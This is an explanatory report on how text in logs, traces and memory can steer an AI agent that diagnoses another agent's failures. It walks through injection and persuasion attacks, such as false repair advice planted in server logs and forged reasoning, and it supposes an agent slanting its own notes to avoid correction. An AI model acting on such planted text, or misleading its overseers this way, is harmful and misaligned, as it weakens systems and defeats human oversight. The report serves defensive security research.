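# Injection and influence risks when AI agents read each other's state for diagnosis

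## What it means for one agent to read another's state

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, choosing which tools to use and when to stop. Definitions vary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the term for systems in which the model controls how the work proceeds, which excludes simple chatbots. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), finds agreement only that agents do some planning and act with some independence toward a goal set by a user.

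Agents work in a loop, which *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes formally. The model reads the text in its context, which begins with its instructions and the user's request. It then chooses an action, such as a database search or a shell command, and receives the tool's output, called an observation. The program running the agent adds the model's reasoning, the action and the observation to the context, and the model rereads all of it before choosing the next action. The step-by-step record of this process is the agent's trace.

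Agents also leave files, messages to one another, and notes in a memory that outlasts the task. The systems around them produce telemetry, which consists of logs of single events, metrics such as processor load, and records of requests as they pass from one service to the next. An agent's state is all the readable material of this kind that it leaves behind. Much of it is ordinary prose, and other people wrote a good deal of that prose, because a trace contains the web pages, emails and error messages that the agent read. A second agent that reads this material to find out what went wrong is the inspecting agent, and the agent it examines is the inspected agent.

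### Why agents read each other's records

A conventional program that hits an error usually stops and reports it. An agent can carry on and deliver a wrong answer without raising an error, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, so somebody has to read the trace. This is slow because a trace may run to hundreds of steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step that introduced the error behind the failure. Later steps often look worse because they inherit the mistake and contain many failed retries.

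People still do most of this reading by hand, according to *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Shanker and colleagues, 2026). But automation is arriving quickly. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rules a correct run should obey, checks a failed run against them step by step, and gives the list of violations to a judge, a language model that evaluates another agent's work. LangSmith Engine, a commercial product, scans the traces of a company's agents, diagnoses recurring faults and proposes code fixes. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also building monitoring and evaluation into their own platforms.

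A second use is incident response. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made an agent that investigates outages generally available on 31 March (AWS, 2026). A third use is routine checking, and IMDA lists agents that monitor other agents as a possible aid to human oversight.

Suppose an online shop uses agent A to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. Agent A looks up the customer's orders, picks the wrong one, and asks the payment service to refund it, including the customer's reason in the request. The service rejects the request because the shop refunded that order months ago, and logs it. Agent A tries four more times, concludes in its reasoning that the payment service is down, saves a note about the outage in its memory, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. A week later the customer complains, and the shop asks agent B to diagnose the failed run. Agent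 B reads the trace, the payment service's log and agent A's memory, then reports a cause and proposes a fix. A correct report would identify the wrong order number as the cause and propose that agent A match the item to the order before requesting a refund.

B could easily misdiagnose a failure even without an attacker. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the best method Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tried found the decisive step in 22 to 60 percent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. A mistaken diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

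### The case for read-only access

Read-only access is permission to read another agent's state but not to change it. In the refund case, B cannot edit A's trace, stop A in the middle of a task or write into A's memory. If B makes a mistake, there is nothing to undo, a person can still discard B's report, and the evidence stays intact for a second reader. This is particularly useful in an investigation, where an investigator with write access could accidentally destroy the record that would expose the mistake.

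Published guidance uses this reasoning. AWS advises customers to "grant only read-only permissions" to its incident agent, so that the agent cannot modify or delete resources. OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based partly on whether it has read-only or write access. Stanford's guide *Know Your Risks* lists read-only actions, such as searching and summarizing, as one characteristic of its lowest risk tier. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool with a read-only label from a trusted source may run without the user's confirmation.

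The distinctions above concern how the reader affects what it reads. The text can also influence the reader, and some of the same guidance treats this separately. IMDA lists read versus write access as a factor in how much damage an agent can do, and exposure to untrusted data as a factor in how likely harm is. The Model Context Protocol maintainers have a second label for tools whose output may contain untrusted content, and they add that the danger of an email search tool depends on the agent's other tools. They cite the "lethal trifecta", programmer Simon Willison's name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. B has the first two as soon as it opens the refund trace. Whether it has the third depends on where its report goes and what other tools it can call.

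AWS recommends read-only access for the agent that handles untrusted text because a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Read-only access limits what the agent can do if an attacker misleads it, but does not make it less likely to be misled.

### How text comes to act on its reader

The best-studied form of this influence is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model reads while working, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Earlier discussion of prompt injection had assumed that the attacker typed into the model directly. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in a web page or code repository for the model to retrieve, and they demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat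 and on code-completion tools. They argued that when a model acts on what it retrieves, processing untrusted text resembles running untrusted code.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input to a website runs as a database command. Programmers fixed that problem by passing the input separately, so that the database can never interpret it as a command. A language model has no separate channel for input. It receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that operation distinguishes an instruction from quoted text.

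Developers label each stretch of text to show whether it comes from the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool, and they train models to treat tool output as information that carries no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels determine how the model internally represents the source of a text. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran a conversation through the model with every line labelled as the user's. Despite the user label, the classifiers still identified passages written in the style of model reasoning as the model's own reasoning.

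Ye and colleagues built an attack that adds forged reasoning to a request or a web page. An absurd justification worked about as well as a plausible one, but rewording the forgery in a different style cut its success from 61 to 10 percent. This suggests a risk for agent B, because the trace it reads from A contains pages of genuine model reasoning, perhaps from the same model that B runs on. It is uncertain how far the result applies to diagnosis, since the study used models from 2025 and did not ask any of them to diagnose another agent's failure. A request to find A's mistake might make B more skeptical of A's conclusions, or the familiar style might still lead B to accept them.

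An injection becomes more dangerous as a run continues because, as Wen and colleagues observe, the injected line stays in the context and the model rereads it at every later step. They count an injection as successful when two traces of the same task, one clean (τ) and one in which a tool has returned contaminated text (τ′), differ in their actions or observations, written Δ(τ, τ′) > 0. This definition fits an agent that sends money or deletes files better than it fits B. A contaminated log is itself a different observation, so B meets the test as soon as it opens the log, whether or not it believes the text. The comparison also misses a changed conclusion in B's final report, which may be the only harm when an agent is diagnosing, because B writes the report after its last action and the report is neither an action nor an observation.

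### Instructions, persuasion and covert signals

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp wants to defraud the shop. One way is to add an injected instruction to the complaint, telling any AI system that reviews the case to recommend a higher refund limit for this account. Such a line at least looks odd in a complaint about a lamp, so a filter or an alert reader could catch it.

The customer could instead write that refunds have been failing for everyone since the shop's last update, that the check for duplicate refunds is faulty, and that other shops have solved the problem by switching the check off. This is persuasion, which means influence through plausible claims or framing, without any instruction to the reader. The explanation fits the evidence because the duplicate check did block A's request. If B accepts it, the fix B proposes will remove the one safeguard that worked. B cannot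 refuse to consider claims about causes, because its job is to weigh them.

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues constructed attacks against agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. The planted text gives a believable but false cause for a fault and a harmful remedy that seems to follow from it. The agents usually flagged ordinary injected commands as suspicious but accepted the false diagnosis. The remedy was phrased as a direction ("upgrade" this, "add" that), so instruction and persuasion are hard to separate in practice. The attack exploited the agents' focus on solving the problem they had been given.

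A covert signal is a message hidden in ordinary-looking content that another agent can pick up and an overseer would miss. A might use the wording or the order of items in its note about the outage to tell B to blame the payment service, while a human reader would see only an ordinary note. B can recognize the signal only if it shares a convention, or perhaps an origin, with A, so covert signals are of little use to a passing customer. Web page text that is hidden from people but readable by a model, which Greshake and colleagues described, is a borderline case because people can't see it, but the model receives an ordinary injected instruction in plain words.

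### Whose words the inspecting agent reads

The places where text could steer B follow the order of its investigation.

| What B meets | Who chose the words | How they could steer B |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint that opens the case | The customer | It suggests what kind of fault to look for, and in which run |
| The customer's message in A's trace | The customer | It may contain an instruction or a ready-made cause |
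| The payment service's error log | The service, with text copied from the request | The customer's words reappear in a technical record |
| A's reasoning | A, after reading the customer's message | B may take over A's belief in an outage |
| A's note in memory | A | It repeats that belief and looks like separate confirmation |
| A's closing message | A | It presents the refund as done |

In the first three rows, the danger comes from an outsider whose words the system recorded. Pasquini and colleagues explain that well-designed software logs failed requests together with the input that caused them, because engineers need that detail to find the fault. Anyone who can cause an error can therefore often write a few words into the log, without any special access. Such text, which an untrusted party wrote or could have influenced, is called tainted text. The same errors may also set off the alert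 that starts the diagnosing agent. LangChain lists users' ratings among the signals that decide which traces its LangSmith Engine reviews, so an outsider might also influence which traces that agent opens before it has read any of them.

The second possible author is a compromised agent. If an instruction in the customer's message has already taken control of A, then A's reasoning, notes and closing message may all serve the customer's purpose, in A's own voice and with nothing to show where the idea came from. A filter that removes the customer's words from the record would miss the instruction where A has restated it. Greshake and colleagues anticipated this mechanism in 2023, describing a model in one application that writes an injection into memory shared with other applications, and prompts that spread between systems like a computer worm.

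The third case is an agent pursuing its own ends. Nobody has attacked A, but A has some aim that an accurate diagnosis would frustrate, such as avoiding a correction to its behavior. This case requires more of A than the others do, since A must expect a reader and write with that reader in mind. But A would also have the most ways to influence the diagnosis, because it decides what its notes contain and, just as important, what they leave out, whereas a customer controls only a few fields in a log.

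An honest mistake can also have much the same effect as deliberate manipulation. A may wrongly believe there is an outage, with no intent to mislead, and B may still copy that belief. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and passes it to other agents, which then order too much or too little stock.

B's own report is the last point of influence, and the borrowed text gains authority there. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents which had accepted a planted cause then supported it with real details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the server software. This made the result more convincing than anything the attacker could have written from outside. LangSmith Engine proposes repairs as changes to the company's code, and LangChain states that the tool never merges them itself. If the shop in the example adopted the same rule for B, an engineer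 would have to decide whether to approve a proposal to switch off the duplicate-refund check, with real log entries attached.

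## Theoretical models of how reading changes the reader

### Biba's integrity rules

Computer security had a formal account of how reading can cause harm long before language models. In the 1970s the US Air Force wanted a shared computer on which trusted and untrusted programs could run side by side. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) proposed rules to keep the untrusted programs from corrupting the trusted ones. The military's existing rules dealt with secrecy instead. Biba's example was a database of interstate transport routes. Anyone may read it, but logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so very few people should be able to change it.

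In Biba's model, every program and every file has an integrity level. Under the strictest version, a program may read a file only if the file's level is at least as high as its own, and may change a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own. A further rule stops a program from calling a program at a higher level. Together, these rules guarantee that information never moves to a higher integrity level. If a program reads file 1 and then writes file 2, the level of file 2 cannot exceed the program's level, which cannot exceed the level of file 1, and the same holds for a chain of any length. Without the reading rule, a single program could read a low-level file and copy its contents into a higher-level one.

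Biba defined a program as observing information when testing that information leads to "a choice of distinct states of the observing subject", which makes reading a change in the reader.

In the refund case, agent B can propose changes to the shop's code, so it has to rank above a customer. A's trace contains the customer's words, which rank lowest, so the reading rule forbids B to open it. Making B's access read-only is not enough to make it safe, because that satisfies only the writing rule.

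Biba also described a looser "ring" policy that closely resembles today's read-only access: a program may read anything, but may not write above its own level. Under this policy, nothing outside the program protects it from what it reads. MITRE made the program responsible for validating its input, and wanted someone to verify that it did so correctly. This was difficult to verify for a program in 1977, and no comparable proof exists for a language model.

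A third version, the low-water mark policy, fits diagnosis better. A program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted file it has read so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to AI agents, so that an agent that has read untrusted data may no longer authorize an action that requires high integrity. B could then read the trace and write its report, but the report would rank no higher than the customer's complaint. Biba found the policy awkward in practice, since a program can lose access to files it needs and must be restarted to regain it. Nearly every trace contains some outsider's text, so B would drop to the bottom level in nearly every case, and the levels would no longer distinguish a heavily tainted log from an almost clean one.

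### The confused deputy

Biba's rules concern what a program reads, while Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) concerns whose permission the program uses afterwards. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there, but the same directory held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had two sources of permission, its own and the user's, and no way to specify to the operating system which one applied to a given write.

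Hardy concluded that a program should hold capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. Under that design, the user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, but did not have one.

An AI agent is in the compiler's position whenever it holds its operator's credentials and reads a stranger's text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the original case: a language model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, the permissions pass through a chain of people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user asks one agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the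 job was read-only, and the finance agent, which has valid credentials, pays. The payment service can check who is calling, but it cannot detect that an email from outside prompted the call. B would create the same path if its report went straight to a repair agent with write access.

Capabilities could stop B from using the shop's permissions on a customer's behalf, but they would not protect B from persuasion, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls judgment manipulation. An operator could prevent this by making B's verdict independent of the trace, but B would then be useless for diagnosis.

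### An epidemic model

Unlike these two accounts, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a probability, using the mathematics of infectious disease. The paper, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, concerns unsafe plans that one agent drifts into by accident and other agents then adopt. The same equations can describe a planted instruction or a false diagnosis. In the model, each agent session is in one of four states.

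| State | Meaning in the model | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | The session's context is clean | B has not opened the trace |
| Exposed | The session has received the harmful text but has not acted on it or passed it on | B has read that the duplicate check is faulty |
| Infected | The session acts on the text and can pass it on | B recommends switching the check off |
| Recovered | The session has corrected itself, or somebody has isolated or reset it | B finds the earlier refund and withdraws the recommendation |

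These states belong to a session and leave the model's weights unchanged, so the same model can be infected in one session and susceptible in another at the same time. Recovery brings no lasting immunity, because a reset session can be reinfected by the same idea.

The first step is the chance that any harmful text appears at all. Let p be the probability that a clean session goes wrong at a single decision. Over M independent decisions,

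P(at least one seed) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_M).

The numbers in the examples that follow are invented. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one seed is about 10 percent after 100 decisions and 63 percent after 1,000. Small tests can't measure a rate this low. Wu and colleagues calculate that 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9 percent. A deliberate attack doesn't depend on a seed arising by chance, because the attacker supplies it.

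The second step is what happens when other agents read the text. Let q be the adoption rate, the probability that a reader who has received the text acts on it or repeats it. Then

P(at least one reader affected) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_n).

With q = 0.4 and five readers, this is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. Even at q = 0.1 it is 41 percent.

The formula treats the readers as independent. Suppose a company asks five inspecting agents for separate opinions on one trace, and the text has a 40 percent chance of misleading each agent. If the agents were independent, the chance that it misled all five would be about 1 percent. But if they are copies of the same model with the same prompt and always succeed or fail together, the chance that it misleads all five is 40 percent, as is the chance that it misleads at least one. A unanimous verdict would then be weak evidence that the diagnosis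 is right.

The third step asks whether the influence keeps spreading. Let d be the number of readers that one affected session reaches before it recovers or somebody contains it. The reproduction number, the average number of further sessions that each affected session affects, is

R₀ = d × q.

With two readers per affected agent (d = 2) and q = 0.4, R₀ is 0.8. The first agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64 more, and so on, for an average total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 affected agents, including the first. At q = 0.6, R₀ is 1.2 and the sum no longer converges, though spread can still die out by chance in the first few steps. If every affected agent reaches exactly two new readers in an unlimited population, the chance that spread never dies out is about 56 percent. Faster containment lowers d, since an agent stopped in half the time reaches half as many readers.

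For systems with several kinds of agent, Wu and colleagues replace the single number R₀ with a matrix. Each entry gives how many agents of one kind a single affected agent of another kind will affect. The matrix can show what an inspecting agent adds. Suppose working agents never read each other, but an inspector reads every trace and writes lessons into a memory that ten working agents share. If the inspector adopts the contents of a bad trace with probability 0.5, and each working agent adopts a bad lesson with probability 0.3, one bad trace leads on average to 0.5 × 10 × 0.3 = 1.5 new ones. The influence can therefore grow even though the working agents never read each other. If the inspector reports only to a person who rejects the bad lessons, R₀ is zero. The inspector may still be wrong about the case it is diagnosing, but the error does not spread to the working agents.

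*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested how far a planted text spreads in simulations of personal assistants that had no direct contact but read documents their users exchanged. In larger simulations with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the text reached 60 to 80 percent of the assistants, through chains of up to eight handoffs. In the main experiments, the attacker had an outside service that restored the text at each handoff, so the results probably overstate how far a text would spread without one.

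Wu and colleagues warn against calculating R₀ from one-step benchmarks, including their own RogueHandoff-20, which measures whether an agent continues another's harmful work. Such a test bears on q for a single handoff but does not measure how many agents will read the result, how quickly anyone will notice, or whether an affected agent passes the text on. Repeated contacts between the same agents and shared causes of failure also shift the threshold. An operator would have to estimate R₀ in the actual deployment.

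### An opinion model

In the epidemic model an agent has either adopted an idea or not. A diagnosing agent is more likely to hold several explanations with different degrees of confidence, and shift between them as it reads. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe such shifts with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which two social scientists developed to explain how people in groups revise their opinions. Agent i's belief bᵢ(t) is a set of probabilities over the possible answers in round t, and it changes as follows:

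bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

The first term pulls agent i back toward sᵢ, its belief before any discussion, and γᵢ is its stubbornness. The second term keeps part of its belief from the previous round, and αᵢ is its resistance to peers. The third term is the influence of the other agents, where wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j. The weights each agent gives add up to 1.

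The model describes a conversation, but it can be stretched to cover B reading a trace. A trace is fixed, so the model would treat it as a neighbor with γ = 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B initially gives the faulty-check theory a probability of 10 percent, that the trace represents a belief of 100 percent in it, and that B has γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5. B's belief rises to about 51 percent after one round and 69 percent after two, and eventually settles near 84 percent. With γ = 0, it would settle at 100 percent. It is an open question whether each rereading of the context counts as another round for a real agent, but if it does, long investigations are riskier than short ones.

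The same mechanism lets one agent take over a group. When everyone else has γ = 0 and α below 1, each round moves them a little toward the agent that never moves, and nothing pulls them back. Abedini and colleagues stress that the stubborn agent needs neither competence nor a high reputation. Persuasiveness speeds up the takeover by raising the weight that others give the agent. If the others are also somewhat stubborn, the group ends at a weighted average of everyone's starting beliefs, and the attacker's share of that average depends on its position. In a star network, where all messages pass through a central hub, an attacker at the hub has a share of 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N, where N is the number of agents and ψ is the pull of peers relative to an agent's own starting belief. With six agents and ψ = 0.5, the share is 58 percent. The weight w does not appear in the formula because the outer agents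 hear from nobody else. This is worrying for diagnosis because an inspecting agent often has a single trace as its only account of what happened.

To test the model, Abedini and colleagues had groups of four to eight agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one agent told to defend a wrong answer. They used six language models and 200 questions, half on common sense and half on choosing the right software tool. The attack success rate here was the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, it averaged 65 percent with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33 percent when everyone talked to everyone, and 24 percent with the attacker at the edge of a star, which is the order the theory had predicted.

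The researchers fitted the equation afterwards to the beliefs that the agents reported; the agents did not compute it themselves. It accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model and the question set. When the researchers fitted it on rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, it accounted for 77 to 97 percent. These high figures make the equation look better than it is, because opinions in such groups usually settle within ten rounds, and late rounds are then easy to predict from earlier ones.

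A harder test is to predict how beliefs change from one round to the next. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, did this with groups of three agents diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. The Friedkin-Johnsen model explained 30 to 37 percent of the variation in these changes when fitted to a run, but only 4 to 12 percent in runs it had not seen. Because it only averages beliefs, no choice of parameters lets a belief leave the range of the initial ones. Yet confidence in the correct disease sometimes rose above every agent's starting level, most clearly with Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model. Pokharel and Dantu attribute this to a hidden belief in each agent that keeps influencing it, but their own model predicted unseen runs well only for Llama and did worse than simple averaging for one of the other two language models.

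That failure matters for inspection because a good investigator can read several mistaken accounts and work out a cause that none of them contains. An averaging model can't represent this, so it may exaggerate how vulnerable a capable reader is to a misleading trace. The model is still useful for comparing positions in a network. Other studies of small groups have found that it fits reasonably well, according to the overview in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), whereas the simpler DeGroot model, which leaves out stubbornness, wrongly predicts that agents will reach consensus.

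### The cost of lower trust

One defense is to give suspicious sources less weight. Abedini and colleagues scored each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers, then told the other agents how far to trust it. For GPT-5 mini, this cut attack success from 19 to 2 percent. But when an attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly, earned a high score and then misused it, attack success rose to 83 percent. Rescoring the agents on a random fifth of the later questions lowered this to 35 percent, still higher than with no defense. The same combination worked much better with Qwen3-235B, where attack success was 8 percent, compared with 22 percent without any defense.

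The method needs questions with known answers, but a company that already knew why its agent had failed would not need a diagnosis. It could use old, solved cases instead, but a patient attacker would build up an honest record on those. Making agents more stubborn also causes problems, because stubborn agents have trouble agreeing, and one that is merely wrong drags the others along. The tradeoff is harsher for B than for a debating group. If B gives the trace little weight, it will be hard to mislead, but it will also miss what the trace correctly shows, and its report will mostly repeat what it already believed.

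### The adoption rate as an unknown

All of these models take the reader's susceptibility as an input. Biba's administrators assign the levels in advance, Wu and colleagues put q into their equations, and Abedini and colleagues estimate stubbornness and trust after watching the agents talk. None of them derives these values from the wording of a log and the training of the model that reads it. A small change in phrasing could move q from 0.1 to 0.7, and the only way to find out would be to run the agent.

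The values are also unlikely to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues let q vary with how much of a plan the reader receives and whether it includes a complete action. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) treats each agent's influence as dependent on the question under discussion, so weights measured on a common-sense quiz may be a poor guide to influence when agents discuss a payment failure. And q can change from one reader to the next. A planted claim may become less persuasive as agents paraphrase it, or more persuasive when an inspecting agent attaches genuine log entries to it, as agents did in the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues. None of these studies measured q for an agent asked to find another agent's mistakes.

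A small test may not show whether q is low enough for influence to fade. With two readers per affected agent, influence can grow only if q is above 0.5. If 8 of 20 agents in a test adopted a planted claim, the estimate of q would be 0.4, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.64.

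## Experiments on agents that diagnose faults from logs

Pasquini and colleagues ran the experiments closest to diagnosis between agents. They attacked agents that find faults in IT systems and recommend repairs. Their attacker has no account on the system, does not know which model the agent runs on, and can only send requests to a public website.

### How the attack works

The attacker's software explores the site and lists every input a visitor can control, including technical fields that browsers fill in automatically. It then puts the attacker's text in these inputs and sends requests that are bound to fail, such as those for pages or users that don't exist. The site logs the failures, often together with the text. On a social network application, 120 requests produced 29 contaminated entries.

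The same errors trigger the agent's investigation. In the main experiments, more than 100 failed requests within a minute set off an alert, and the agent began to investigate. In one run, it spent its first four steps on performance metrics, then opened the web server's log at the fifth and found the planted text.

The text gives a false cause for the errors and proposes a harmful repair. Because the attacker produced the errors, they can make the explanation fit. They can also use a standard scanning tool to find out which server software the site runs and mention it in the text.

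Pasquini and colleagues tested this on three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for such agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They used two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, while Flash adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures. Each design ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted one of three harmful repairs: adding a software source the attacker controls, downgrading a program to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack succeeded if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. It failed if the agent had no answer after 35 steps.

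### Results and failures

The attack succeeded in 90 percent of trials.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade 93%, untrusted software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The rate was 82 percent for Flash on GPT-4.1, which combined the stronger agent with the stronger model. The researchers attribute GPT-4.1's better resistance to its detecting that the text was out of place, since a username field in a log would not normally contain repair advice.

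Attacks failed in three ways. In some runs, the planted text never reached the agent. This was the usual problem at the online shop, which produces a lot of telemetry that outsiders cannot influence. In other runs, the agent read the text but ignored it or gave it little weight. This happened most at the hotel site, where outsiders could influence only the recorded web addresses, whose encoding garbled the text. In the remaining failures, the agent recognized the attack.

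The paper's breakdown lists 20 failed attacks, two more than a 90 percent success rate implies. Agents recognized the attack in only 4 of them, and in 9 the attacker's text never reached the agent. Excluding those 9 runs, agents adopted the false diagnosis about 94 percent of the time. This estimates q, the adoption rate in the epidemic model, but only for these models and this kind of text. The attacks also needed very little text, with the attacker's software at the online shop averaging fewer than six contaminated entries per 100 requests.

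The attack can work without an alert. In a smaller test, the researchers asked the most resistant combination, Flash on GPT-4.1, to check the systems for anomalies without telling it that anything was wrong. It still recommended the attacker's repair in 11 of 15 runs.

### Open instructions and plausible explanations

Pasquini and colleagues then replaced the false explanation with each of ten standard injection phrases from public sources, such as demands to ignore all previous instructions, and placed the harmful repair after the phrase. They used the setting easiest for the attacker (the social network, ReAct and GPT-4o), switched off the model's external safeguards, and tried each phrase three times.

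None of these attacks succeeded. In 54 percent of runs the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures against whoever had sent it. In 43 percent it ignored the text and reported an unrelated cause, and in the rest it ran out of steps. About 30 runs are too few to rule out a low success rate, but enough to rule out one near 90 percent.

The results probably differ because an open instruction asks the agent to abandon its task, and developers have trained models to resist such instructions. The false explanation helps the agent finish its task, because the log already contains a cause and a repair that it can submit. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking usually means that an AI system finds a shortcut that counts as success without doing the intended work, but here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

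Several of the ten phrases came from attacks on chatbots and involved novels or role play, so they differed from the false explanation in relevance as well as in form. The experiment therefore cannot show how well an instruction written in the language of server maintenance would have worked.

A similar gap appears outside log diagnosis. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied text that imitates trusted data, such as an email whose body contains what looks like a second email from a known sender. The deceived agent still does what its user asked, but relies on false facts. Against strong defenses, attacks using open instructions succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, while attacks using forged data succeeded up to 50 percent of the time.

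### Why detectors and reviewers miss it

Pasquini and colleagues also ran three injection detectors on every line the agents received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of the false explanations, and DataSentinel, an academic system, caught 15 percent. None raised a false alarm on clean text. The detectors look for attempts to take control of a model, and a mistaken remark about a server isn't one. A detector reading one line also can't check the state of the server to see whether the remark is true.

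A filter can therefore do well on a test that leaves out plausible false diagnoses. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) put a filter in front of a model that reads security logs. Detection of planted text rose from 25 to 94.5 percent, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless lines. But the planted texts came from standard collections of jailbreak prompts, some disguised with encodings or fake system labels, and did not include plausible false diagnoses.

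Human review is also less reliable than it seems, because agents add true details, such as the server's exact version, to the false diagnosis. An engineer who checked the version and found it correct might trust the rest of the report. A second model reviewing the report could make the same mistake.

### Limits of the study

OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the newer of the two was already harder to fool. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether each attack had succeeded. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors, but with so few checks the error rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. They also assumed that the defender neither expected the attack nor adapted to it. No attack succeeded when they added their own defense, AIOpsShield, which replaces text from outsiders in the telemetry.

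The experiments are also limited because the applications had no fault. The attacker's own requests caused the errors, so there was no real technical cause for the agents to find instead of the planted explanation. In the refund case there is a real mistake, the wrong order number, and agent B might find it and discount the customer's theory.

The agents in these experiments also read the logs of ordinary software, while B reads another agent's trace. This could make B easier to fool, because repair advice looks strange in a username field but would look normal in a trace, which is full of sentences about what went wrong and what to try next. Pasquini and colleagues did not test this.

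### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on newer models. A survey from November, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), still cites the original study when it describes telemetry as a channel attackers can write to.

The nearest substitute is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which tested eight models on investigating problems in a cloud system. Shah placed 32 harmful texts in cloud logs, error reports and the output of automated software builds, and tried each one five times per model. The agents had tools for running commands, but the test software intercepted the commands before they took effect. The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one.

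| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 1% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column, for read-only inspection, counts only commands. Its low figures show that most of the models followed the order not to act, but not whether the log misled them. A model that recommended the planted repair in its report would score as having resisted, whereas Pasquini and colleagues would have counted the same report as a successful attack.

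Shah's texts contained explicit commands, and many worked. This partly fills a gap left by the ten standard phrases. In five trials of each text, GPT-4o always resisted one that openly announced an override and always followed one that cited an invented company procedure. Devstral justified running a planted command by stating that the logs documented the resolution. Instructions can therefore succeed as explanations do, by looking like a normal part of repair work.

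A model could resist the planted command and still be affected by the planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the text in 72 percent of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19 percent of trials it ran some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. It ran no such commands on ten harmless records, tried five times each. Claude Opus 4.6 ran such commands in 16 percent of trials with planted text and 18 percent without it, so its dangerous commands are not evidence of influence. The software classified commands using simple text patterns that Shah did not validate.

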